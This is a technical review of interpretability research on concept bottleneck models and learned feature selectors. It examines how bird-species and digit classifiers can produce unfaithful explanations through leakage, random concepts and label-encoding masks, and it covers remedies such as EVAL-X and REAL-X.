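NEC = (nonzero weights in the final layer) / (number of classes)

A model of 200 bird species with 1,000 nonzero weights has an NEC of 5, however long its list of concepts. Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models at an NEC of 5, because a person can easily inspect five concepts. The table gives some of their results at that NEC. The first two columns use CLIP's image representation. The last uses a network already trained to recognise the CUB species, and LaBo does not support that network.

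| Concepts | ImageNet | CUB | CUB, bird-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.0% | 25.4% | 68.9% |
| Label-free CBM | 52.9% | 31.4% | 53.5% |
| LaBo | 24.3% | 42.0% | – |
| VLG-CBM | 59.7% | 60.4% | 75.8% |

With CLIP's representation, random concepts fall well behind VLG-CBM. With the bird-trained network, they beat Label-free CBM by 15 points and come within 7 points of VLG-CBM, presumably because that network separates the species so well that even random mixtures of its activity are informative. An NEC of 5 therefore doesn't ensure that random concepts perform poorly on every network, and anyone who reports accuracy at a fixed NEC should run the random control on the same network.

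The limit also restricts only the number of concepts, not what they mean. A model with one concept per species, each a disguised species name, would have an NEC of 1 and could be perfectly accurate. VLG-CBM's training makes this possible to some extent. An object detector marks which concepts appear in each training photograph, but Srivastava and colleagues have it check only for the concepts that a language model wrote for that photograph's species. If the language model wrote a phrase for only one species, the detector can mark it as present only in photographs of that species.

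A low NEC makes the displayed explanation more faithful to the model. Concept models often show people only the five concepts that counted most. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each CUB species. This changed 81% of LaBo's predictions and 49% of Label-free CBM's, but only 0.1% of the predictions of VLG-CBM, which they had trained at an NEC of 5. A top-five list therefore omits much of what LaBo's output depends on.

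### How random concepts can rebuild the network's activity

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe conditions under which random concepts lose nothing at all. They study models that add a concept layer to a network someone has already trained. For each image, the network's activity is a list a of d numbers. They make three assumptions:

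1. The activity varies in only m dimensions, within a flat subspace. So a = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers and U is a fixed matrix.
2. The network's original classifier is linear, with class scores Wa.
3. The concept scores are c = σ(Pa), where P is a random matrix with at least m rows and σ is a function that one can undo, such as tanh.

A final layer can then undo σ, which gives Pa, or PUz. Because P is random, the equations for z have a unique solution with probability 1. Solving them gives z, multiplying by U gives the activity a, and multiplying by W gives the original class scores:

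class scores = W U (PU)⁺ σ⁻¹(c)

Here (PU)⁺ is the pseudoinverse of PU, the matrix that solves the equations. Although the concepts are meaningless, the output matches the original network's on every image.

Two dimensions are enough to show this. Suppose the activity consists of a₁ and a₂, and the network outputs "tern" when a₁ − a₂ is positive and "gull" when it is negative. Pick some arbitrary weights and give the resulting scores arbitrary names:

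"red legs" = 2a₁ + a₂

"black cap" = a₁ + 3a₂

Suppose the final layer computes 0.8 × "red legs" − 0.6 × "black cap", which equals a₁ − a₂. For a photograph with activity (3, 1), the concept scores are 7 and 6, and the final layer outputs 5.6 − 3.6 = 2, so the answer is "tern", as before. The explanation would be that red legs counted for a tern and a black cap counted against one. Real terns have black caps, but the "black cap" score does not measure caps.

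One random concept would not be enough, because activities of (3, 1) and (2, 3) both give "red legs" a score of 7, though the network calls one a tern and the other a gull. Two concepts would still be enough if the network had a third number that always equalled a₁ + a₂, because the activity would still vary in only two dimensions. Srivastava and colleagues' theorem guarantees zero error only with as many concepts as there are numbers in the representation, whereas the new argument requires only as many as the dimensions in which the activity varies, which may be far fewer.

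Real activity doesn't lie exactly in a flat subspace. Schmalwasser and colleagues point to evidence that it lies near a curved surface of low dimension. By a known theorem, enough random projections roughly preserve distances on such a surface, and the number needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension. A final layer may have to be nonlinear to use this, so exact reconstruction with a linear layer is an idealisation.

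Their experiments show the same pattern, but only approximately. They trained linear final layers on growing numbers of random concepts, using CUB, two collections of small everyday images, and a synthetic dataset. As the number of concepts grew, accuracy approached that of the original network, and a separate linear model could reconstruct the network's activity with less error. Models with meaningful concepts did only marginally better than models with the same number of random ones.

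### Checking the concept scores directly

Accuracy can't show whether a concept layer is faithful, so Schmalwasser and colleagues define faithfulness without it. They call a layer faithful if its settings minimise the expected error between its scores and the true concepts, on the kind of images that the model will classify. In the terms used here, this is faithfulness to the input, not to the model. The standard is also relative, so if the network doesn't encode leg colour, the best possible layer would count as faithful even though it could do little better than guess.

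They identify two ways for a concept layer to fail:

- **A shift between datasets.** The layer may learn "striped" from one collection of images and then have to recognise stripes in images that look quite different. To measure the shift, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a simple classifier to tell the two collections apart from the network's activity. If its error rate is ε, they estimate the divergence as 2(1 − 2ε). This is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. The measure needs no concept labels for the new images.
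- **Systematic errors in machine-made concept labels.** A model such as CLIP may label a boat whenever there is water. Random mistakes tend to cancel out in training, but mistakes that go along with some feature the network detects will teach the layer that feature. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore measure the average size of the labelling errors and their correlation with the network's activity. Both must be substantial for the layer to go wrong.

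They tested this on Elements, a dataset of computer-generated objects, such as a red striped square, where the true concepts are known. For each concept layer, they compared two final layers. One learned from the data as usual. The other was a fixed rule that gives the right class if the concept scores are right, so it can't compensate for wrong ones. Random guessing would be correct about 3% of the time.

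| How the concept layer learned | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained final layer | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from VLG-CBM's object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

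The trained final layer hid every failure. The noise row also supports the claim that random labelling mistakes do little harm. The estimated divergence correlated with the drop in concept accuracy between datasets, at above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 in a test with CUB and Broden, a collection of images with concept labels. The CUB and Broden test covered only four pairings of the two datasets.

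The correlation measure for label errors is less convincing. It ranks the object detector as the best source of labels, with an average correlation of 0.142 against CLIP's 0.152, but the model trained on the detector's labels was almost useless under the fixed rule. That model still had better concept accuracy than the one trained on CLIP's labels. The mismatch probably arises because most concepts are absent from any one image, so a layer can score well by usually predicting "absent" and still be unable to identify the object.

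Calculating these errors also requires the true concept labels, and people use machine labels to avoid collecting those. The detector's failure on Elements may not carry over to photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the failure to the detector being trained on natural images, whereas Elements shows geometric shapes on white backgrounds. On CUB, Srivastava and colleagues found that the detector detected 97% of the concepts present and that 72% of its detections were correct.

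### What equal accuracy leaves open

Accuracy is a poor test of whether a model's concepts are meaningful, because meaningless concepts can predict just as well. On Elements, the layer with perfect concept scores and the layer trained on very different images both led to 100% class accuracy. The concepts in a real model might still be right. If the "red legs" score in the two-dimensional example had really tracked leg colour, the final layer would have used the same weights.

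True concept scores don't guarantee a true explanation either, because the final layer may use a score for something other than the concept it is named after. By one measure, Schmalwasser and colleagues found more leakage with the perfect concept layer (0.56) than with the one trained on very different images (0.41).

When the real concepts beat the random ones, as VLG-CBM's do at an NEC of 5, it takes fewer of them to separate the classes than it would take random directions. This could be because they are visible features that were detected correctly, or because they are disguised labels. Swapping descriptions between classes, as Roth and colleagues did, is a stricter control in one respect, since it keeps the vocabulary and style and changes only which class each description belongs to.

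Swapping the names of the concepts in a finished bottleneck model would not affect its accuracy, because the final layer receives only numbers. If "red legs" and "black cap" were exchanged in every explanation, every prediction would stay the same even though the explanations had changed. Comparing accuracies is therefore not enough to find out where a bird model's accuracy comes from, which is the subject of *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*.

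## Where the accuracy of bird concept models comes from

A concept model can identify birds more accurately than its concepts allow in two ways. Its label predictor may use information that the displayed scores don't contain, which makes the explanation unfaithful to the model. Or the scores may depend on parts of the photograph that their names don't refer to, which makes the explanation unfaithful to the input, even if the label follows exactly from the scores. Saralajew and colleagues checked how much the concept labels in the CUB dataset reveal about a species, then tested for both problems on that dataset.

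### Concept labels that belong to the species

For each CUB photograph, one worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marked 312 attributes as present or absent and rated how certain they were about each. Most concept models use a simplified version of these labels from the 2020 paper by Koh and colleagues that introduced concept bottleneck models. Koh and colleagues marked an attribute as present for a whole species if workers had marked it in most photographs of that species. They then dropped attributes present in too few species, which left 112 to use as concepts.

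These class-level labels give each species its own combination of concepts. A model that recognises a common tern can therefore get all 112 concepts right, including leg colour, without examining the legs. The labels are a one-to-one code like those described in the selection argument, except that each species' code is a set of 112 yes-or-no answers that looks like a description.

Saralajew and colleagues found that the class-level labels agreed with the workers' marks for the same photographs in about 82% of cases. Keeping only the marks that workers were surest of raised this to 84%, so uncertain marks explain little of the disagreement. Some disagreements occur because a part is hidden, as with the tern whose legs are out of frame. But in nearly two-thirds of them, the worker saw a concept that is marked absent in the class-level label. Class-level labels are set by majority vote, so they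 omit any feature that shows in only a minority of a species' photographs, such as the plumage of one sex.

Concept models typically score about 95% against class-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model that reported only what each photograph shows would score about 82%, so anything well above that must come from recognising the species. This is a little too strict, because some of the disagreements are workers' mistakes, and a model that identified features more accurately than the workers might agree with the class-level labels more often. But they also found that models trained on class-level labels matched about 81% of the workers' marks, which supports their conclusion because copying out the class-level labels would have done about as well.

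Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers to name the species from the workers' marks alone. The best one was right for 37.5% of test photographs. Guessing would be right for 0.5%, so the marks are informative, but published concept models often exceed 70%. A model could legitimately do better than 37.5%, because workers make mistakes and because yes-or-no marks omit differences of degree that a model could use. They treat the figure as the middle of a rough range, but a gap of more than 30 points still needs an explanation.

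### Predictions that bypass the scores

A *concept embedding model* represents each concept by a list of numbers, or embedding, instead of a single score. It computes two lists from the photograph, one for the concept being present and one for its being absent, then mixes them in proportion to the concept's score. Each list in the audited model had 16 numbers, so the label predictor received 1,792 numbers for the 112 concepts, while a person would see only the 112 scores.

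Saralajew and colleagues tested whether the extra numbers mattered by training a linear classifier to name the species from the finished model's scores alone. They did the same for a plain concept bottleneck model, and again after rounding every score to yes or no.

| Concept labels | Model | Model's own accuracy | From its scores | From yes-or-no scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level | Concept embedding | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
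| Class-level | Plain bottleneck | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Per-image | Concept embedding | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Per-image | Plain bottleneck | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |

When the linear classifier received only the scores, the concept embedding model's accuracy fell by 7.2 points under class-level labels and 15.3 under per-image labels. The classifier reached 75.0% and 68.6% when it received the embeddings instead, so it wasn't too weak to identify the species. The embeddings contained information about the species that people couldn't find by inspecting the scores.

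The plain model's smaller losses are harder to interpret. Its label predictor was trained with the rest of the model, but the linear classifier was trained afterwards, which may explain some or all of the gap.

Parisini and colleagues developed a measure of leakage that compares how much information a predicted concept carries about the label with how much its true value carries. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied it to models trained on automatically discovered concepts. The concept embedding model leaked about twice as much as the plain one (0.098 against 0.052, with one training run each). Another design scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so a low leakage score is no evidence that a model uses its concepts.

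### Why the scores carry more than their concepts

The plain model's scores identify the species far more often than the workers' marks do. Continuous scores can carry extra information about the label even when nobody has trained them to predict it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, using handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all the 4s and 5s from the data, so the true answer to both was always no. After training the concept scores, they trained a second network to tell from the scores whether a digit was odd or even. The true answers would have given 50% accuracy, but the scores gave 69%.

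A score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no. For instance, an image of a 9 may get a slightly higher "is a 4" score than an image of a 0, though both scores are close to zero. The second network can use such differences.

Training the concepts and the label together makes this worse. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) graded arthritis in knee X-rays using one clinical concept at a time. A predictor given the concept's true value had an average error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, so their concept scores contained information about the grade beyond what the concept provides. Training the label predictor separately, on true concept values, gave errors close to those of the true-value predictor, and Margeloiu and colleagues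 recommended this independent training.

A jointly trained model gains more from leakage when concepts are missing. Mahinpei and colleagues invented a task in which the label depends on three independent facts, and gave a model only two of them as concepts. A network using the true values of those two reached 0.875 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The jointly trained concept model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have carried information about the third fact.

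Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez also identified short concept lists as a cause in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), their remedy was to use yes-or-no concepts, let each concept's prediction depend on the others, and add a separate channel for whatever the list omits. The channel improves accuracy but makes the model harder to interpret and correct, according to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024).

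Yes-or-no concepts don't solve the problem on CUB either. With per-image labels, rounding the scores lowered the species accuracy recoverable from the concept embedding model by 13.5 points and from the plain one by 5.1. With class-level labels, it lowered each by less than one point, because the 112 yes-or-no answers are already enough to identify the species.

### Restricting what each score can see

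Saralajew and colleagues next built a series of models in which they could block possible sources of species information. Each concept score came from the patch of the photograph that best matched the concept. A linear classifier then predicted the species from these scores alone.

The researchers first varied how much of the photograph could affect a patch's score. In ResNet50, a standard image network, most or all of the photograph can affect the score. BagNet, a variant of ResNet50, limits this to a small square. The models in the table were trained on class-level concept labels but not on species labels.

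| What each patch score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72% |
| A square of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| A square of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| A square of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Much of the species information in ordinary concept scores thus disappears when the model is limited to a local patch. Saralajew and colleagues point out that 43% is close to the 37.5% that can be reached from the workers' marks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 43% comes from a model trained on class-level labels. The same model trained on per-image labels reached only 25%.

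Some of the lost accuracy probably came from legitimate information. A tiny square can't show a bird's overall shape or the pattern of a whole wing, so a model limited to it will miss concepts that a person could see. Saralajew and colleagues also acknowledge that changing the network may change more than the patch size, and that they didn't test every combination of settings. The sweep is good evidence that distant parts of the photograph contribute information about the species, but it doesn't show how much of it is improper.

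Joint training had a clearer effect. Training the 33-pixel model on species as well as concepts raised the accuracy of species predictions made from its concept scores from 43% to 55%. But the scores matched the concepts they are named after less well, with concept accuracy falling from 90.4% to 70.6%.

Scores can also carry species information in their size. A standard concept model calculates the score for concept i as

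s_i = ‖w_i‖ ‖g(x)‖ cos θ_i

where g(x) is the list of numbers representing the image, w_i is the concept's list of weights, and θ_i is the angle between them. The cosine measures how well the image matches that concept. The length ‖g(x)‖ is the same for all concepts, so a large value pushes many scores toward their extremes at once. In one standard model, the two lengths explained 99.7% of the variation in the scores. Fixing both lengths reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, but concept accuracy only from 82.8% to 81.6%. Someone who checked only concept accuracy would hardly have noticed the difference.

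### The head stands in for the rest of the bird

Saralajew and colleagues could trace each of the 33-pixel model's scores to the patch that produced it. Workers had also marked the positions of 15 body parts on the CUB photographs, so the researchers could check whether the patch was near the right part. They counted a match if the patch's centre was within about 34 pixels of the part, in an image 224 pixels wide. They included only photographs in which the part was visible, the worker had marked the concept as present with reasonable certainty, and the model had predicted it.

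| Part the concept describes | Match, class-level labels | Match, per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When trained on class-level labels, the model often based its scores for body, wing and tail concepts on the head. Every tern photograph has the label "red legs", even if the legs are out of view, so an image patch that reliably identifies terns predicts that label better than the legs do. The head provides many such patches because heads differ a lot between species.

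Per-image labels reduced the problem considerably for bodies and wings, but hardly at all for legs. A stricter test compared pairs of concepts that describe the same feature on different parts, such as a white breast and a white throat. The chosen patch was closer to the correct part 52% of the time with class-level labels and 57% with per-image labels, compared with 50% by chance.

Plain and concept embedding models don't have comparable saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a score. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to examine concept models in 2021. On their example photographs, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the map for "leg color" missed the leg, even in the independently trained model. They warned that saliency methods may not suit concept models.

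In a more direct test, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept describes and measured how far the concept's score fell. In the concept embedding model, where scores run from 0 to 1, the average fall was 0.034. Blurring a random area lowered the score by half as much. Yet blurring the part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so it had removed information the prediction depended on, while the score that should have reflected the loss barely changed.

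The 33-pixel model's scores, which run from −1 to 1, fell by an average of 0.437, but this apparent improvement comes mostly from head concepts. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135. The two models also differ in network, image cropping and the cases tested, so the meaningful comparison is between each model's target blur and its own control.

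### Corrections that have the wrong effect

When a person corrects a concept score, the label predictor calculates the species again. Researchers call this an intervention.

Suppose that the "red legs" score responds to a black cap, because the two go together in the training photographs. The label predictor has learned that a high score is strong evidence for a tern. Given a photograph of a white-headed gull with red legs, the model gives "red legs" a low score and correctly answers "gull". Someone sees that the legs are red and raises the score. This correction is accurate, but it makes the prediction worse, because a high score normally indicates a black cap and the label predictor may now change its answer to "tern".

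Saralajew and colleagues make this argument in general terms but didn't test interventions. Other researchers usually simulate interventions by replacing the predicted concepts with the dataset's labels and measuring whether species accuracy rises. With class-level labels, the corrections come, in effect, from someone who already knows the species and enters "red legs" for every common tern, even if its legs are out of frame. After enough corrections, the label predictor receives the species' full set of concept labels, so accuracy can rise even if no concept score responded to the right part of the bird.

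### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If "scales" is missing from a list for classifying animals, a model that uses only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles, and few people will want to use it. A model with an incomplete list needs another source of information about the label.

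Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must divide into a part that an intervention changes and a residual part. Let C be the true concepts, R the residual parts, X the image and Y the label. The first condition is *sufficiency*:

I(Y;R | C) ≈ I(Y;X | C)

The residual contains any information in the image about the label beyond what the concepts provide. The second is *localisation*, which requires the information a concept adds about the label to be in the part that an intervention changes.

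To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective. It sets all concepts to their true values and penalises the remaining errors in the label. With the concepts known, the uncertainty left about the label is

H(Y | C,R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y;R | C)

Training can't change H(Y | C), so it can reduce the errors only by putting more of the information about Y that C lacks into the residual. This doesn't imply localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects localisation to emerge because it is easier for a network to use the true values it receives than to encode the same facts again elsewhere.

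The main experiment used a CUB list cut from 112 concepts to 22. A model whose label predictor was trained independently, on the true concepts, reached 47.6% species accuracy. A model with 500 extra unlabelled numbers beside the concepts reached 73.3% with the new training term. Its concept scores were about as good, and it also responded well to corrections. Of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, an average of 4.3 were the same in both models. Two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting points shared an average of 4.5.

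These results show that leakage sometimes prevents useful corrections, but not always. On the 22-concept list, several leaky models, including a concept embedding model trained without random corrections, hardly improved with corrections until Espinosa Zarlenga added the training term.

The results are weaker evidence about whether the explanations are true. The corrections and the concept scores both used class-level labels, so a model could do well on both by recognising species. The definition of benign leakage has the same gap because it concerns only amounts of information. Two "red legs" scores with identical values carry identical information even if one comes from the legs and the other from the head, so a model could satisfy both conditions and still fail the blurring test.

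Espinosa Zarlenga treats CUB's full list of 112 concepts as complete, while Saralajew and colleagues call CUB incomplete. Each is right about a different set of labels. The class-level labels determine the species exactly, so I(Y;X | C) is zero and benign leakage has nothing to add. The per-image labels describe what is actually in each photograph, but they identify only 37.5% of the birds, so they leave much more for leakage to add.

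Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage may be worthwhile, but want researchers to identify where a model's accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. That seems the better policy. A model with 500 unlabelled numbers may be a good classifier that people can correct, but its users should know that its 22 concepts explain only part of what it does.

### A penalty on information about the image

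Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, tried to reduce leakage by penalising concept scores for containing too much information about the image. In their objective, Z is the network's internal representation of the image, and C now stands for the predicted concepts:

I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) − β I(X;C)

Training increases the first two terms, which keep the concepts tied to the representation and useful for the label. The last term is the penalty, and β sets its strength. The table shows how one version of the penalty affects a jointly trained model with continuous scores on CUB. The impurity scores measure how much extra information about other concepts the model's representations contain, so lower is better.

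| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| Concept accuracy | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| Impurity within single concepts | 4.69 | 2.01 |
| Impurity spread across concepts | 66.3 | 62.3 |
| Average species accuracy during corrections | 54.4% | 65.6% |

The penalty improved every measure, and it also raised species accuracy in the six other kinds of concept model that Galliamov and colleagues tried on CUB. However, the correction figures are puzzling because they don't fit the paper's statement that the penalised models improve steadily with each correction. By the paper's formula, each figure is an average over different numbers of corrected concept groups, yet both are lower than the accuracy with no corrections.

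It is also unclear whether the penalty works for the intended reason. Galliamov and colleagues found that some models without it retained less information about the image than the penalised ones. They suggest that the unpenalised models discard useful information, while the penalty removes only irrelevant information. Their tests with six values of β were inconclusive.

The objective also favours scores that encode only the species over scores that describe the photograph. Scores that perfectly identify 200 equally common species must contain at least log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits of information about the image. A pure species code contains exactly that much, so it reaches the highest possible I(C;Y) with the lowest possible penalty. With class-level labels, the code also gets every concept right. Scores that also recorded whether a particular tern's legs were in view would contain more information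 about the image without identifying the species any better, so their penalty would be larger.

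## Feature selectors that signal the answer through what they select

Feature attribution can reveal the label through its choice of features, even though it looks safer than a list of named concepts. This happened with the handwritten digits, which a reader identified from one pixel.

Many attribution methods are slow because they run the classifier on a large number of altered copies of each input. L2X, the method that Chen and colleagues described in *Learning to Explain*, and a later method called INVASE instead train a network to choose the features, so explaining a new input takes a single step. Each has two main parts:

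1. A selector receives the whole input x and outputs a mask s, which marks the features to show.
2. A predictor receives the masked input m(x,s), in which a blank marker replaces every hidden feature, and predicts the label y.

Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, in *INVASE*, add a third network, but it only helps to train the selector. The selector and predictor train together to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

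log q(y | m(x,s)) − λR(s)

Here q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label, R(s) is a penalty that grows with the number of features shown, and λ is the weight on that penalty. L2X has no such penalty because its user fixes the number of features in advance. The label y can come from the dataset or from a model that someone wants to explain.

Training a new predictor makes sense because the original classifier was never trained on inputs with most of their features blanked out, so its output on them may mean little. But a predictor trained on one selector's masks can also learn to infer the answer from which features the selector chose.

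### A code made of pixel positions

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. Suppose the top row of pixels is blank in every image. The selector could identify the digit and then show one pixel from that row, the first for a 0, the second for a 1, and so on.

The explanation for an image of a 7 would then be a single blank pixel in the eighth position. Its value is the same for every digit, so only its position matters. Once the predictor has learned which of the ten positions stands for which digit, it can give the correct digit a probability of 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so if R(s) counts the pixels shown, the total is −λ. A selector that showed 40 pixels of the pen stroke would score −40λ at best. Training therefore favours the code, and any other assignment of ten positions to the ten digits would do equally well. The selector does all the recognition,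 and the explanation doesn't show how.

Jethani and colleagues proved that this is a general property of the objective. By their first lemma, if the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the selector shows at most one feature of each input at the optimum. The selector needs a different mask for each of the K classes. With D features, D masks show exactly one feature and another shows none, so there are enough masks whenever K is no larger than D. Showing more features would increase the penalty without improving the prediction. MNIST has 785 such masks for ten digits.

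If the input leaves the label uncertain, the mask has to convey a probability instead of a class. There are 307,721 masks that show at most two of 784 pixels, enough to encode very precise probabilities even if the predictor ignored every pixel's value.

The lemma describes the optimum, which training may not reach. L2X, the method behind the one-pixel result, came close, with an accuracy of 96.0% compared with 97.8% for a model that received whole images. Jethani and colleagues had chosen each method's settings to show as few pixels as possible while staying within 5% of the full model's accuracy. This reasonable-sounding rule also favours a code, since a code needs the fewest pixels. INVASE showed much the same pixels whatever the digit, which Jethani and colleagues attributed to poor optimisation with so many features.

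### Features that decide which others matter

A selector can also show relevant features while leaving out an important one. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is the best guide to the patient's risk. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. Troponin matters for every patient because it determines which image to use.

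A selector could check the troponin level and then show the predictor only the image that corresponds to it. The predictor would learn that a heart image means abnormal troponin, so it wouldn't need the blood test. A doctor reading the explanations would never find out that troponin played a part.

The second lemma generalises this to labels that come from a decision tree whose branches end in different sets of features. Showing only the features at the end of the branch predicts the label as well as showing those features plus the ones that determine the branch. Explanations that omit the determining features score better under the objective because they show fewer features.

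To test this, Jethani and colleagues used three artificial datasets with eleven features, where the sign of the eleventh determined which of the others produced the label. L2X selected the eleventh feature for 24%, 31% and 62% of inputs in the three datasets, and INVASE for 41%, 47% and 38%. Under the lemma, an optimal selector would select it for 0%. Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to incomplete training in INVASE and to the fixed number of features L2X selects, which can leave room for an extra one.

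In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) show that the branches don't need to use different features. Suppose an ice-cream seller makes sales only on days of at least 25°C. The selector can hide the temperature on warm days and show it on cold ones, and the predictor can learn that a missing temperature means a warm day. The predictions stay just as good, while the average penalty falls by λ times the share of warm days. If half the days are warm, half the explanations will leave out the temperature.

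Their theorem shows only that such a solution exists and scores better than the intended one. In their experiments on similar artificial data, however, INVASE selected the deciding feature for about 51% of inputs and L2X for about 58%. INVASE found between 83% and 90% of the relevant features. That figure rose above 99% when Ellinson and colleagues added the deciding feature by hand wherever it was missing, so nearly all the features INVASE missed were deciding features.

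### A reader that never learned the code

A selector can signal the label through its choice of pixels only if the model that makes the prediction has learned what those choices mean. Jethani and colleagues therefore built EVAL-X, a separate prediction model trained on randomly masked images. Each pixel in a training image has an independent 50% chance of being hidden, so the pattern of hidden pixels is unrelated to the digit, and EVAL-X can learn only from the pixel values. After training, it predicts the label from the pixels a selector chose.

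Training a new reader on the selector's own masks would not be an adequate test, because that reader could learn the code as well.

Jethani and colleagues also used random masks to train the predictor in a new method, REAL-X. Its selector is still trained to make the predictor accurate with few features, but the predictor never adapts to the selector. As a control, they built BASE-X, which uses REAL-X's optimisation procedure but trains the selector and predictor together. The table shows how often each method's own predictor and EVAL-X identified the MNIST digit correctly from the same selections.

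| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With L2X's single selected pixel, a classifier that hadn't been trained on the code did little better than the roughly 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most informative because it shows that joint training caused most of the gap. BASE-X also signaled some 1s and 7s by selecting only a few pixels or none.

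The EVAL-X scores only approximate what the selected pixels reveal. Coin flips decided which pixels EVAL-X saw in training, so it saw about 392 of the 784 at a time, hardly ever fewer than 350, and had practically no training on selections as small as one pixel. No single pixel could identify 96% of handwritten digits, so the verdict on L2X is safe, but the middling scores for INVASE and BASE-X are less certain. On data with only eleven features, Jethani and colleagues could check EVAL-X against 2,048 separate models, one for every possible subset. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than those models but ranked the methods in nearly the same order. A deeper weakness is that EVAL-X can score an encoding explanation above a non-encoding one, as Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) prove in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*.

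On the three artificial datasets, REAL-X selected the deciding feature every time. It also selected slightly more irrelevant features than INVASE, because a predictor that has to handle random masks indicates less precisely which features matter.

Ellinson and colleagues keep joint training but try to make the mask invisible. Their method, Hide&Seek, replaces each hidden value with a random draw from the same feature's values elsewhere in the data, instead of a blank marker. A hidden temperature becomes another day's temperature, so the predictor can't easily detect that anything is missing. In their tests, Hide&Seek typically showed the deciding feature for all inputs. It took about 5 seconds to run, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and well over an hour for INVASE.

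They also argue that leakage is impossible in an ideal version, which would draw replacements that fit the features still shown, but this argument wrongly treats the set of hidden features as fixed. The selector chooses that set after receiving the input. Suppose the input includes 100 coin flips unrelated to a yes-or-no label. The selector could keep the flips that match the label, with heads for yes, and let random draws replace the others. It would keep about 50, and about half of the 50 replacements would match by chance. About 75 of the 100 flips would then match, so the predictor could work out the label by taking the majority. Random replacement may still be enough in practice, because it forces a code like this to show many features, here about 50, and the penalty would usually rule that out.

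### Chest X-rays and two radiologists

Jethani and colleagues repeated the comparison on 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. The selectors chose blocks of pixels. Doctors diagnose an enlarged heart from its outline and its width relative to the chest, so a good explanation should show those edges.

A model given the whole X-ray was right 78.0% of the time, and every selector's own predictor reached at least 73%. When EVAL-X made the predictions from the selected features instead, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% for L2X and from 74.3% to 51.7% for BASE-X, and it was 52.3% for INVASE. Guessing would give about 50%. REAL-X had the highest accuracy of the selectors under EVAL-X.

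Two radiologists then compared the methods on 50 of the test X-rays. For each X-ray, they saw all four selections in random order and ranked them by whether the selections gave enough information for the diagnosis, with ties allowed. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57.

So the explanations the radiologists found most plausible were also the ones from which EVAL-X could best predict the label. This agreement is encouraging because the radiologists judged the selections by medical knowledge, while EVAL-X had learned only from X-rays and labels. But the radiologists ranked the other three methods in the opposite order to EVAL-X, although differences of about two percentage points could easily be chance with 300 test images. The radiologists also judged whether the selected blocks would support a diagnosis, not whether REAL-X's predictor had used them as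 a radiologist would.

### What counts as leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give a formal definition. Let x_S be the values of the features shown. A selector has no label leakage if, for every selection it could make,

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, the selector chose S)

The left side is the probability of the label given only the values of the selected features. The right side is also conditioned on the fact that the selector chose exactly those features. In the pixel code, a blank pixel in the top row gives no information about the digit, so the left side is about 0.1 for a 7. But the selector chooses the eighth pixel only when the digit is a 7, so the right side is 1.

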